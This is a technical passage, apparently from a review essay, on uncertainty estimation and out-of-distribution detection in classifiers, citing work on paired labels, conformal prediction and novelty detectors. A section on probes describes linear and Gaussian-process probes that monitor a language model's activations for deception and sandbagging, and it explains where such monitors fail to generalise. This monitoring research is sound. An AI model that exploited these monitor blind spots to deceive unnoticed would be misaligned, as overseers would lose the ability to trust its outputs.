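On the five artificial problems from the earlier comparison, the Gaussian densities raised the AUROC from at most 86% to between 97% and 99% for both forests and networks. The false positive rate at 95% recall was still high, at 28% to 41%, but the original models had rates of 64% to 97%. On familiar data, the original models did as well or better with plenty of training examples but worse with few.

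Densities are much harder to estimate when there are more than two features. A full covariance matrix for the 200 features of the road-sign images has 20,100 separate entries, but Grimmett and colleagues trained on only 400 images.

This method doesn't represent a spread either. If A were three times as common as B, the probability of B at x = 100 would be 0.25, the same as in a crowded region where a quarter of the labels are B. The fitted model's total density distinguishes the two cases, since it is negligible at x = 100 and high in the crowded region, but Bayes' rule divides it out. A program could keep this information by reporting the total density next to the probability.

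### Distance inside networks and trees

A neural network can give an unfamiliar input features close to those of familiar ones. Two methods from 2020, DUQ and SNGP, reduce this risk by constraining the network to give different inputs different features. DUQ then measures how far an input's features are from a learned centre for each class. Its confidence falls as the distance to the nearest centre grows, but it doesn't represent a spread of possible predictions. SNGP does represent one, because it replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, which has a posterior over functions of a single set of features.

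SNGP has since served as a standard comparison and as a building block. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) used it as both in *Experts Don't Cheat*. They tested it on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people, so the share of people choosing each label was known. SNGP predicted these shares about as well as an ensemble of eight networks. But its estimated variance averaged 0.005, while the actual squared error of its probabilities was 0.052. The test photographs resembled the training photographs, so this error had little to do with distance. A measure of distance can't detect when a network misjudges an input that lies among its training examples.

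In Andonovikj and colleagues' regression tree with Gaussian process leaves, each node sends an input left or right according to a weighted sum of its features. The weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values, so different draws can send the same input to different leaves. After each draw, the program measures the distance d from the input to the centre of the leaf's training examples, scaled by how widely they are scattered. It then computes

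w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − τ)/T))

where τ sets how far counts as outside and T sets how abrupt the change is. The leaf's prediction gives weight 1 − w to the average of its training targets and weight w to a Gaussian process fitted to them. The program mixes the variances in the same way. For a leaf that covers the stretch from 2 to 3, with τ = 3 and T = 0.5, w is 0.07 at x = 3, 0.99 at x = 4 and 1 at x = 100.

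The final variance combines the average variance within the leaves that the draws reached and the variance between those leaves' predictions. The method therefore still averages over plausible models, but inside one tree. With a single feature, nearly every draw would probably send x = 100 to the same outermost leaf, so the uncertainty there would have to come from the Gaussian process. The method is designed to express ignorance outside the data. Within a leaf's range, the leaf's variance is little more than a small constant however widely the targets scatter, so it barely reflects noise in the data.

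### Two coins

The third premise is therefore false in general, but the stronger claim that you can't tell from a single probability why it is 0.5 still holds.

Suppose someone has tossed one coin a thousand times and seen 500 heads, and has never tossed a second coin. If they started out considering every bias equally likely for each coin, their probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both. A few more tosses of each coin would barely change the first probability but could change the second a lot.

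| | Now | After one more head | After ten more heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin with 1,000 tosses | 0.500 | 0.5005 | 0.505 |
| Coin never seen | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.917 |

Nearly all the uncertainty about the familiar coin is data uncertainty, and the mutual information is about 0.0007. The other coin is the earlier case, where the probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the mutual information was 0.28.

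*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) mentions a long-standing criticism that using equal probabilities to represent complete ignorance makes ignorance indistinguishable from knowing that the outcomes are equally likely.

This makes no difference to a single bet on the next toss, because the expected loss depends only on the probability. A robot that had to stop or go immediately would therefore act the same way in both cases. The difference matters when the robot can take another look first, or when people are deciding which examples to label. It also matters for several tosses of the same coin. The probability that the next two both come up heads is 0.25 for the familiar coin and 0.33 for the other.

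The claim is about a single probability, and a single model may have other outputs, such as the W-SVM's one-class test or the total density in Dey and colleagues' method. A virtual ensemble gets a spread of predictions from the partial sums of one boosted model. Another idea is to train a classifier to output its knowledge uncertainty as a second number.

### What a loss on single labels rewards

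Several kinds of neural network attempt this. Instead of a probability for class B, the network outputs a distribution Q over possible probabilities θ. A narrow Q is supposed to mean that the network has enough evidence about θ, and a wide Q that it doesn't. Training compares Q with the observed label y, using the average loss

L₂(Q, y) = average of L₁(θ, y) over θ drawn from Q

where L₁ is an ordinary loss for probabilities, such as the log loss or the squared error.

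Bengs and colleagues asked whether a network that minimises this loss would represent its uncertainty faithfully. They studied the simplest case, repeated tosses of one coin, and set two requirements. First, the expected uncertainty in Q should never rise as tosses accumulate, and should fall at some point. Second, with unlimited tosses, Q should shrink to a single point at the coin's true bias.

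The loss fails the first requirement. Both common choices of L₁ are convex, so replacing a wide Q with a single point at its mean never increases the average loss over Q. For example, after two heads and one tail, Bayes' rule with a flat prior gives a wide distribution over the bias, with an average log loss of 0.75 on the three tosses. A point at θ = 2/3 has a loss of 0.64. Training would therefore lead to the point, which expresses complete certainty about the bias after three tosses.

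The usual repair adds a penalty, λ times the divergence of Q from a flat distribution, which rewards a wide Q. Bengs and colleagues prove that the loss still fails if λ is too small or too large, although their bounds may leave a range in between. For the log loss, a short calculation shows that for any fixed λ, the best Q is the one Bayes' rule would give after 1/λ tosses with the observed share of heads. With λ = 0.01, the network would be as uncertain as after 100 tosses, whether it was trained on three or a million. Setting λ to 1 divided by the number of tosses gives the correct answer, but then the designer supplies the amount of evidence instead of the network learning it.

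Their simulation fits this account less well than the theorems do. For a fair coin and λ = 1, the uncertainty shrank with more data. The entropy of Q fell from 9.6 bits after 10 tosses to 3.2 bits after 100,000, where about 10 bits is a flat distribution and 0 is a point. The results depend almost entirely on the number of tosses divided by λ, as they would if the program had applied the penalty once to the whole dataset instead of once per toss. The simulation is good evidence that λ controls the reported uncertainty, but weaker evidence that more data wouldn't reduce it.

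The negative result assumes that the network learns Q by minimising a loss of one of the proposed types, and that the loss compares Q with one label at a time. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that some other loss might work. The result also does not apply to Gaussian processes and other Bayesian methods, because their spread comes from a prior. Bengs and colleagues think that learning about knowledge uncertainty from ordinary labels has to be Bayesian, and that the prior will then influence the model's uncertainty estimates.

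### Paired answers to the same input

Johnson and colleagues drop the premise that each training input has only one label. They collect two independent answers to each input, for example from two people who label the same photograph, and train one model to predict the pair.

Pairs contain the missing information. Take three groups of coins, each of which a model can't tell apart, and toss every coin twice.

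| Coins in the group | Two heads | One of each | Two tails | Variance of the biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fair | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Biases spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.08 |
| Half always heads, half always tails | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.25 |

In every group, a single toss comes up heads half the time. Two independent tosses of a coin with bias θ both come up heads with probability θ², so the variance of θ within a group is the probability of two heads minus the square of the probability of one head. The last column gives this variance. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model whose predictions of pairs are calibrated also has the correct variance for the true probabilities, averaged over the inputs it treats alike. Ordinary training on pairs with the log loss encourages this calibration.

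They describe the method as letting a student cheat. A student who doesn't know the answer does better after a look at someone else's, while an expert gains nothing. The variance for an answer y is

V(y) = p(y) × (p(y | other answer was y) − p(y))

For the fair coins, seeing one head leaves the probability of another at 0.5, and V is zero. For the coins that always land the same way, one head raises that probability to 1, and V is 0.25.

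One experiment used a small language model trained on true statements about the digits of π. When asked about digit 2,506, which it had not learned, the model gave the sentence "That's the number six" a probability of 1.0%. When the model was also shown the same sentence as another answer to the question, the probability rose to 3.3%. The ratio of the first probability to the second, 0.29, serves as a confidence score. The first probability alone would be a poor score, because a correct sentence can also be improbable when there are many correct ways to answer.

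Johnson and colleagues tested each method on the photographs with many labels, comparing the variance it predicted with the actual squared error of its probabilities. In the harder version of the test, they scrambled the centre of each image and added extra classes.

| Method | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
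| Evidential network, which outputs Q | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Ordinary network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| SNGP trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's spread was the same in both versions, although its error nearly tripled. Training on pairs brought the predicted variance close to the error, and for SNGP it did so without reducing accuracy. The other methods also had access to both labels but used them as separate examples.

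The variance from pairs measures how much the true probabilities differ among inputs that the model fails to distinguish, whereas the spread measures how much the plausible models differ from one another. The two can differ when the model family is too simple. In an artificial problem with one feature, an ensemble and a Gaussian process each fitted a smooth curve that missed a rapidly varying stretch. With plenty of data, the plausible models converged to the same wrong curve, so their spread was small, but the variance from pairs still revealed that the fit was missing something.

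*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the method from two labels per input to any number k. With more labels, the model can learn the whole distribution of true probabilities, not only its variance, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Two labels are enough to measure uncertainty by squared error. The data required grows steeply with k, because ten classes have 100 possible pairs of labels but 100,000 possible sequences of five.

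They also describe a version that leaves the original classifier unchanged, much as Platt's method does, so it would work with an SVM or boosted trees. It groups inputs that receive the same probability and uses several labels for each input to learn what the group contains. Suppose a classifier gives many X-rays a 50% probability of showing a bone that needs a cast. If two doctors often disagree about the same scan, the scans are ambiguous. If the doctors always agree, half of the scans clearly need a cast and half clearly don't, but the classifier can't tell them apart.

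In many problems, a second label isn't available. Ahdritz and colleagues note that a patient has only one outcome. Asking two doctors for their opinions would measure how ambiguous the scan looks to doctors, not how uncertain the outcome is.

The guarantees also hold only on average over inputs like those in the training data. In the π experiment, the confidence score should never have exceeded 1, but it occasionally reached 10,000 or more, mostly when the model had produced a malformed sentence unlike anything in its training data. The one-feature example has the same problem at x = 100. Near x = 3, every pair of labels is two Bs. Boosted trees trained on pairs would learn this, apply it to every input that falls in their outermost leaves, and predict a variance of almost zero at x = 100.

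## Abstaining and detecting unfamiliar inputs in practice

When a label is uncertain, a system can stop, refer the input to a person or switch to a simpler backup. Most rules for when to do so compare an uncertainty score with a threshold. Li and colleagues argue that the usual scores can't support a rule for rejecting out-of-distribution inputs. A classifier's probabilities express uncertainty about which known label fits, and this is poor evidence of whether the input came from the training distribution.

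### Uncertainty about the label is not uncertainty about the origin

Suppose the two classes in the one-feature example overlap around x = 1.5. A boosted classifier assigns a probability near 0.5 to an ordinary input there and a probability near 1 to the query at x = 100. A rule that rejects inputs with probabilities near 0.5 therefore rejects the ordinary input and accepts the distant one.

Li and colleagues found both errors on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Many of the photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label can be correct and a good classifier should be unsure. The researchers compared these ambiguous but familiar images with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the 1,000. The AUROC for telling the two apart was only about 60%.

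Confident mistakes were common. The researchers tested 14 networks with four standard uncertainty scores, including the highest class probability and the entropy. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the networks accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. The scores did about as well as guessing at telling pictures of striped textures from familiar images.

Detectors that measure distance between features instead of uncertainty can also fail to recognize unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and a detector based on the distance to each class's features had an AUROC of 54%.

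Larger networks learn more varied features, but detection improves only slowly with size. For the largest network in the study, the researchers trained a linear detector on labelled examples of the OOD images it had to detect, and its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still more than five points short of perfect. Detectors in practice do worse because nobody can train them on the unfamiliar inputs they will receive.

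Li and colleagues extend the objection to model averaging. They fitted a Bayesian last layer to a trained network's features to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection got worse, until the averaged model performed much like the single most probable one. With unlimited familiar data, they argue, the posterior would shrink to one model and its predictions would have no spread on any input, although OOD inputs would still exist.

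The last step of the objection, that more data makes the plausible models agree, is too general. It holds for a last layer with a fixed number of weights, because enough data can determine them. But a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel and a short, fixed length scale keeps its prior variance at x = 100 however many examples lie between 0 and 3. The objection is much stronger for unseen classes that land among the familiar ones, where more data does produce agreement.

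Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs has limits. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as a third, "unfamiliar" class. It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. They also trained a network to be uncertain on a large set of outside images. This improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by over 10% on known classes whose appearance had changed.

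### Whether a system needs to know the origin

When a system has to act on a label, it matters most whether the label is right. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argued this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), three years before Li and colleagues published their objection. Guérin's group judges a monitor, a program that decides which predictions to discard, by how many wrong predictions it rejects and how many right ones it keeps. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same standard for inputs both in and out of distribution.

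There is no clear point at which inputs become out-of-distribution. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%. A monitor that rejected all the images at the first step would discard four correct labels for every wrong one.

The other reason is that classifiers make mistakes on familiar inputs too. The researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector by giving it the true origin of every image. In most of the 18 tests with new classes, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. It did worse when the shift was a change in appearance.

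Those tests probably overstate the detector's usefulness, because OOD images make up a large share of them. Suppose a classifier with 93.7% accuracy on familiar images processes 10,000 images, of which 100 show new classes. It makes about 624 mistakes on the familiar images and 100 on the new ones. A perfect OOD detector would catch only the 100 mistakes on new classes, about 14% of the total.

This reply applies to some of the evidence against uncertainty scores. Li and colleagues also tested a language network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. It accepted more than 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI, which they counted as OOD. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the network may have labelled many of these examples correctly, in which case accepting them was not a mistake. Li and colleagues advise deciding first whether a system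 should cope with a shift or report it.

The reply doesn't work for inputs from unseen classes. Every label the classifier can give them is wrong, so confidently labeling a dog "cat" is a failure by either standard.

Safety engineers have another reason to care where an input comes from. They support a system's approval with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe under stated operating conditions. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that this guarantee no longer applies outside those conditions, even if the system happens to behave well there. For example, a Chinese traffic sign falls outside the safety case of a car developed for Europe, even if the car reads the sign correctly.

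Hodge and her co-authors also criticise researchers who treat "in distribution" and "safe" as the same thing. A detector that is right 99% of the time can still allow serious hazards in the remaining 1%. The right response can depend on the kind of shift, since a car may need to treat a blurred road sign differently from one it has never encountered. A single uncertainty score doesn't distinguish the two. They consider ensembles and similar approximate averaging methods inadequate for most safety-critical uses at run time, but suitable for testing before deployment and for low-risk functions.

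### A benchmark that contained its own answers

Some poor results come from a flaw in the test rather than in the detector. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 32.6%, far worse than guessing, for a detector tested on scanned documents. The test treated memos as out-of-distribution, but the network had trained on memos, and the detector's sample of familiar documents included them. The detector correctly ranked memos as familiar, but the test counted this as failure.

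Balachandran then removed the memos and retrained the network. The table gives the AUROC in per cent before and after. The last row is for a linear classifier trained with labels for the OOD documents, and shows how much information the signals contain.

| Detector | Memos in the training data | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Response to disabling parts of the network | 32.6 | 91.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.5 | 93.7 |
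| Nearest-neighbour distance | 63.4 | 92.4 |
| Linear classifier with OOD labels | 100.0 | 98.5 |

The two distance detectors measure how far a document's features lie from familiar ones. Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how much the familiar features vary in each direction.

The leak affected one way of splitting one document collection. Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of familiar and OOD datasets for the same pattern and found only one match, a pair that is hard for other reasons. This kind of contamination therefore can't explain the ImageNet results. In 19 clean tests, linear classifiers with OOD labels reached AUROCs between 87% and 100%, and no detector fitted only to familiar data matched them. This supports Li and colleagues' view that such detectors fall short because they lack information about the OOD inputs.

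### Why guarantees from familiar data do not carry over

Platt's method and other forms of calibration adjust probabilities to match the labels of held-out familiar examples. Conformal prediction uses such examples to replace the single label with a set of labels, and guarantees how often the set contains the true one.

*High Performance, Low Reliability* (De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) uses a common version of the procedure. Each held-out example gets a score of 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier assigned to the true label. With 99 held-out examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the held-out examples, the score of its true label is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to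 100th, so it ranks in the first 90, and the set includes the true label, 90% of the time.

The step about equal likelihood fails for an input unlike the training data. In the one-feature example, the boosted model of 1,000 trees gives every held-out example's true label a probability of 0.9975, so the threshold is 0.0025. At x = 100 the model also gives B a probability of 0.9975, so the set contains only B. If that region belongs to class A, every set there is wrong. The conformal intervals in the engineering test with buildings failed in the same way.

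If the classifier's probability instead returns to 0.5 far from the data, both labels score 0.5 at x = 100. With a threshold of 0.3, both scores are too high, so the set is empty. A system could treat an empty set as a reason to abstain. But the evidence that the input is unfamiliar comes from the underlying probability, and the 90% guarantee still doesn't apply that far from the data.

De Melo Costa and colleagues applied the procedure to 112 tabular datasets, with a target of 90%. They compared boosted trees with tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on many artificial tables. These networks approximate Bayesian averaging in a single pass, so the study loosely compares averaging with single-boundary classifiers. The researchers reported the usual accuracy measure, AUC. They also grouped test inputs by the size of their label sets and reported the worst group's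 coverage, which is the share of sets that contain the true label.

| Type of model | AUC, % | Coverage of the worst group, % |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular foundation models | 87–89 | 49–52 |
| Boosted trees | 86 | 53–54 |
| Logistic regression | 82 | 58 |
| Nearest neighbours | 82 | 64 |

On 20 artificial datasets with noisy, poorly separated classes, the gap was much wider, with 84% for boosted trees and 61% for foundation models. The researchers conclude that boosted trees give more trustworthy uncertainty estimates.

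Unless the researchers excluded empty sets, though, the measure could give a more accurate classifier a worse score just for producing them. If a classifier's top label is right 97% of the time, listing only that label for every input would exceed the 90% target, so the procedure leaves some sets empty, and these never contain the true label.

The test rows came from the same tables as the training rows, so the comparison measures coverage on familiar data, not out-of-distribution detection. De Melo Costa and colleagues leave distribution shift to future work.

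### Probes on language models

Single-boundary classifiers are still used inside much larger systems. When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier, often logistic regression, that researchers train on these activations to detect a property of the text, such as whether the model's answer is deceptive. The probe has one flat boundary in a space of thousands of dimensions, and when used for monitoring, it has to classify conversations unlike those in its training set.

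In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe to detect deception from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model. They trained it on role-playing scenarios and applied it to two datasets about insider trading and one about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Its AUROC, which measures how well it separated deceptive from honest answers, was 87% and 71% on the insider-trading datasets and 61% on sandbagging. Probes trained on each dataset's own examples reached between 87% and 95%. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect deception, but the first probe had learned the wrong boundary for these datasets.

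The same training examples could produce better boundaries. Yoo and Skapars split the activations into their 100 main directions of variation, then used labelled answers from the new datasets to search for the directions that transferred best. Probes that used 15 or fewer of these directions and were trained only on role-playing reached about 93% on the harder insider-trading dataset and 83% on sandbagging. If these probes also fit the role-playing data about as well as the original probe, they are the kind of plausible model that training a single boundary discards.

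Choosing among these models is harder without labels from the new datasets. Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to describe each direction and judge whether it would generalise. Probes restricted to the 19 top-rated directions reached 88% and 66% on the same two datasets. The study didn't measure whether the probes' confidence was lower when they were wrong, so it doesn't show whether a monitor could have abstained at the right times.

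The alternative based on averaging is the Gaussian process probe, which Wang and colleagues used for their questions about olives. It places a distribution over possible probes and measures how much they disagree. Wang and colleagues also tested it on image models, with uniform random noise as the out-of-distribution input, and the disagreement detected the noise about as well as the best of several standard methods.

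Random noise is easy to detect, but the kernel in these probes suggests why they might miss harder cases. The correlation between two inputs' scores is the cosine of the angle between their activation vectors, after adding a 1 to the end of each, so distance matters much less than direction. Applied directly to the one-feature example, this kernel gives x = 3 and x = 100 a correlation of 0.95. Knowing the score at x = 3 would remove about 91% of the prior variance at x = 100, and the probe would treat the query as nearly familiar. Noise images presumably produce activations in new directions, which this kernel can detect, but a new kind of deception may not produce such activations.

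Averaging simpler, linear probes did not work well even on familiar concepts. Wang and colleagues randomised a concept's labels so that the correct probability was 0.5, then trained 100 linear probes on random resamples of the data. With eight or more examples, the average prediction moved close to 0 or 1, whereas the Gaussian process probe's predictions centred on 0.5 when it had enough evidence.

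Activations can also provide useful uncertainty estimates without averaging. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) describes Bayesian and non-Bayesian probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Even the non-Bayesian probes did significantly better than the model's own top probability, so some of the benefit comes from using the activations, whether or not the probe is Bayesian.

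### Deliberately constructed inputs

Guérin and colleagues count adversarial inputs as a type of OOD data and describe them as samples modified to make a network fail with high confidence. The changes can be too small for a person to notice.

Averaging gives no general protection against this. An averaged probability is still a function of the input, so a person who can calculate or approximate it can search for inputs where it is high and wrong. Most plausible models make the same mistake on these inputs. They may be harder to find than inputs that mislead one model, but nothing in the argument from robotics rules them out. Its first premise describes what generally happens as inputs move away from the data, and an attacker needs only one exception.

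A Gaussian process classifier with a short length scale returns to a probability of 0.5 far from the training data, so an unfamiliar input can get a confident prediction only if its features are close to those of training examples. If a neural network computes the features, a strange image can still have features that close.

### Adding a separate novelty detector

Another option is to leave the classifier unchanged and measure unfamiliarity separately. In the one-feature example, a program could store the training inputs and reject any input more than one unit from the nearest one. It would reject x = 100 whatever probability the classifier assigned, but it would still accept a member of the unseen class C at x = 2.5.

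Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors that use parts of the classifier from those that wrap a second algorithm around it. A built-in detector needs less computation, but its performance depends closely on the classifier's. A second algorithm gives a more independent check and can be designed for the task, but engineers must also test and maintain it.

Estimating how probable an input is under the training distribution can fail as the second algorithm, even when the estimate is correct. Li and colleagues show why with an example in which familiar inputs come from a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density for the familiar data treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual, and it detects the OOD inputs with an AUROC of about 86%. Ranking inputs by their value gives 92% because it uses the fact that OOD inputs tend to have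 higher values, which cannot be learned from the familiar data alone.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, measured what a second score adds when a system must reject both OOD images and images it would misclassify. They accepted an image only if its top probability and its familiarity score each passed its own threshold. The table gives the error rate among accepted images on ImageNet, averaged over systems that accept from none to all of the familiar images. Every accepted OOD image counts as an error.

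| Scores | Error with near-OOD images, % | Error with far-OOD images, % |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 24.1 | 9.8 |
| Top probability and nearest-neighbour distance | 22.9 | 7.9 |
| Top probability and Mahalanobis distance | 22.6 | 7.7 |

The second score removed about a fifth of the errors with far-OOD images, but only about 6% with near-OOD ones. These gains are optimistic because the calculation uses the best pair of thresholds in hindsight, so it can never show that adding a second score does harm.

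A deployed system has to fix its thresholds in advance. In a smaller experiment, Li, Sha and colleagues chose thresholds using one set of OOD images and tested them on a different set, of handwritten digits. The F1 score for accepting correct labels was 24.4 with the top probability alone and 26.0 with both scores. With the best thresholds for the digits, using both scores would have given an F1 of 31.9. Not knowing what the OOD inputs would look like lowered F1 by 5.9 points, more than the 1.6 points gained by adding the second score.

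The gains are smaller still for predicting when a classifier will mislabel inputs from known classes. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) built a three-step detector that needs no further training of the network.

1. It removes the main directions of variation from an image's features, since these mostly separate the classes and the top probability already reflects them.
2. In what remains, it measures the distance to the 100th nearest training example of the predicted class, using only examples that the network labelled correctly.
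3. It converts the distance and the top probability to a common scale and combines them, with a weight chosen on familiar validation images.

The researchers tested it on corrupted photographs, unusual natural ones, and drawings and other renditions of known objects. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for separating correct from wrong labels, averaged over 77 test sets. The two distances in the middle columns are standard versions that don't use the first step.

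| Network | Top probability | Nearest-neighbour distance | Mahalanobis distance | Shin and Kim's combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 85.4 | 49.4 | 42.3 | 85.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.3 | 52.5 | 80.7 | 85.8 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.2 | 68.4 | 77.6 | 84.1 |

Distance alone predicted mistakes poorly, and on the first network it did no better than guessing. The combination helped most where the top probability was weakest. It matched or beat the top probability in 379 of 385 tests on five networks, and its largest loss was 0.02 points.

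The detector requires little computation compared with an ensemble. For ImageNet, it stores about 0.6 gigabytes of reference data and adds about 50 microseconds per image. However, Shin and Kim acknowledge that it cannot flag an image whose features are typical of the wrong class.

False alarms can waste people's time as well as computation. Suppose one input in 1,000 is OOD, and a detector flags all of these but also flags 5% of familiar inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, it raises 100 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so a person who responds to every alarm will find an OOD input about once in every 51 alarms.
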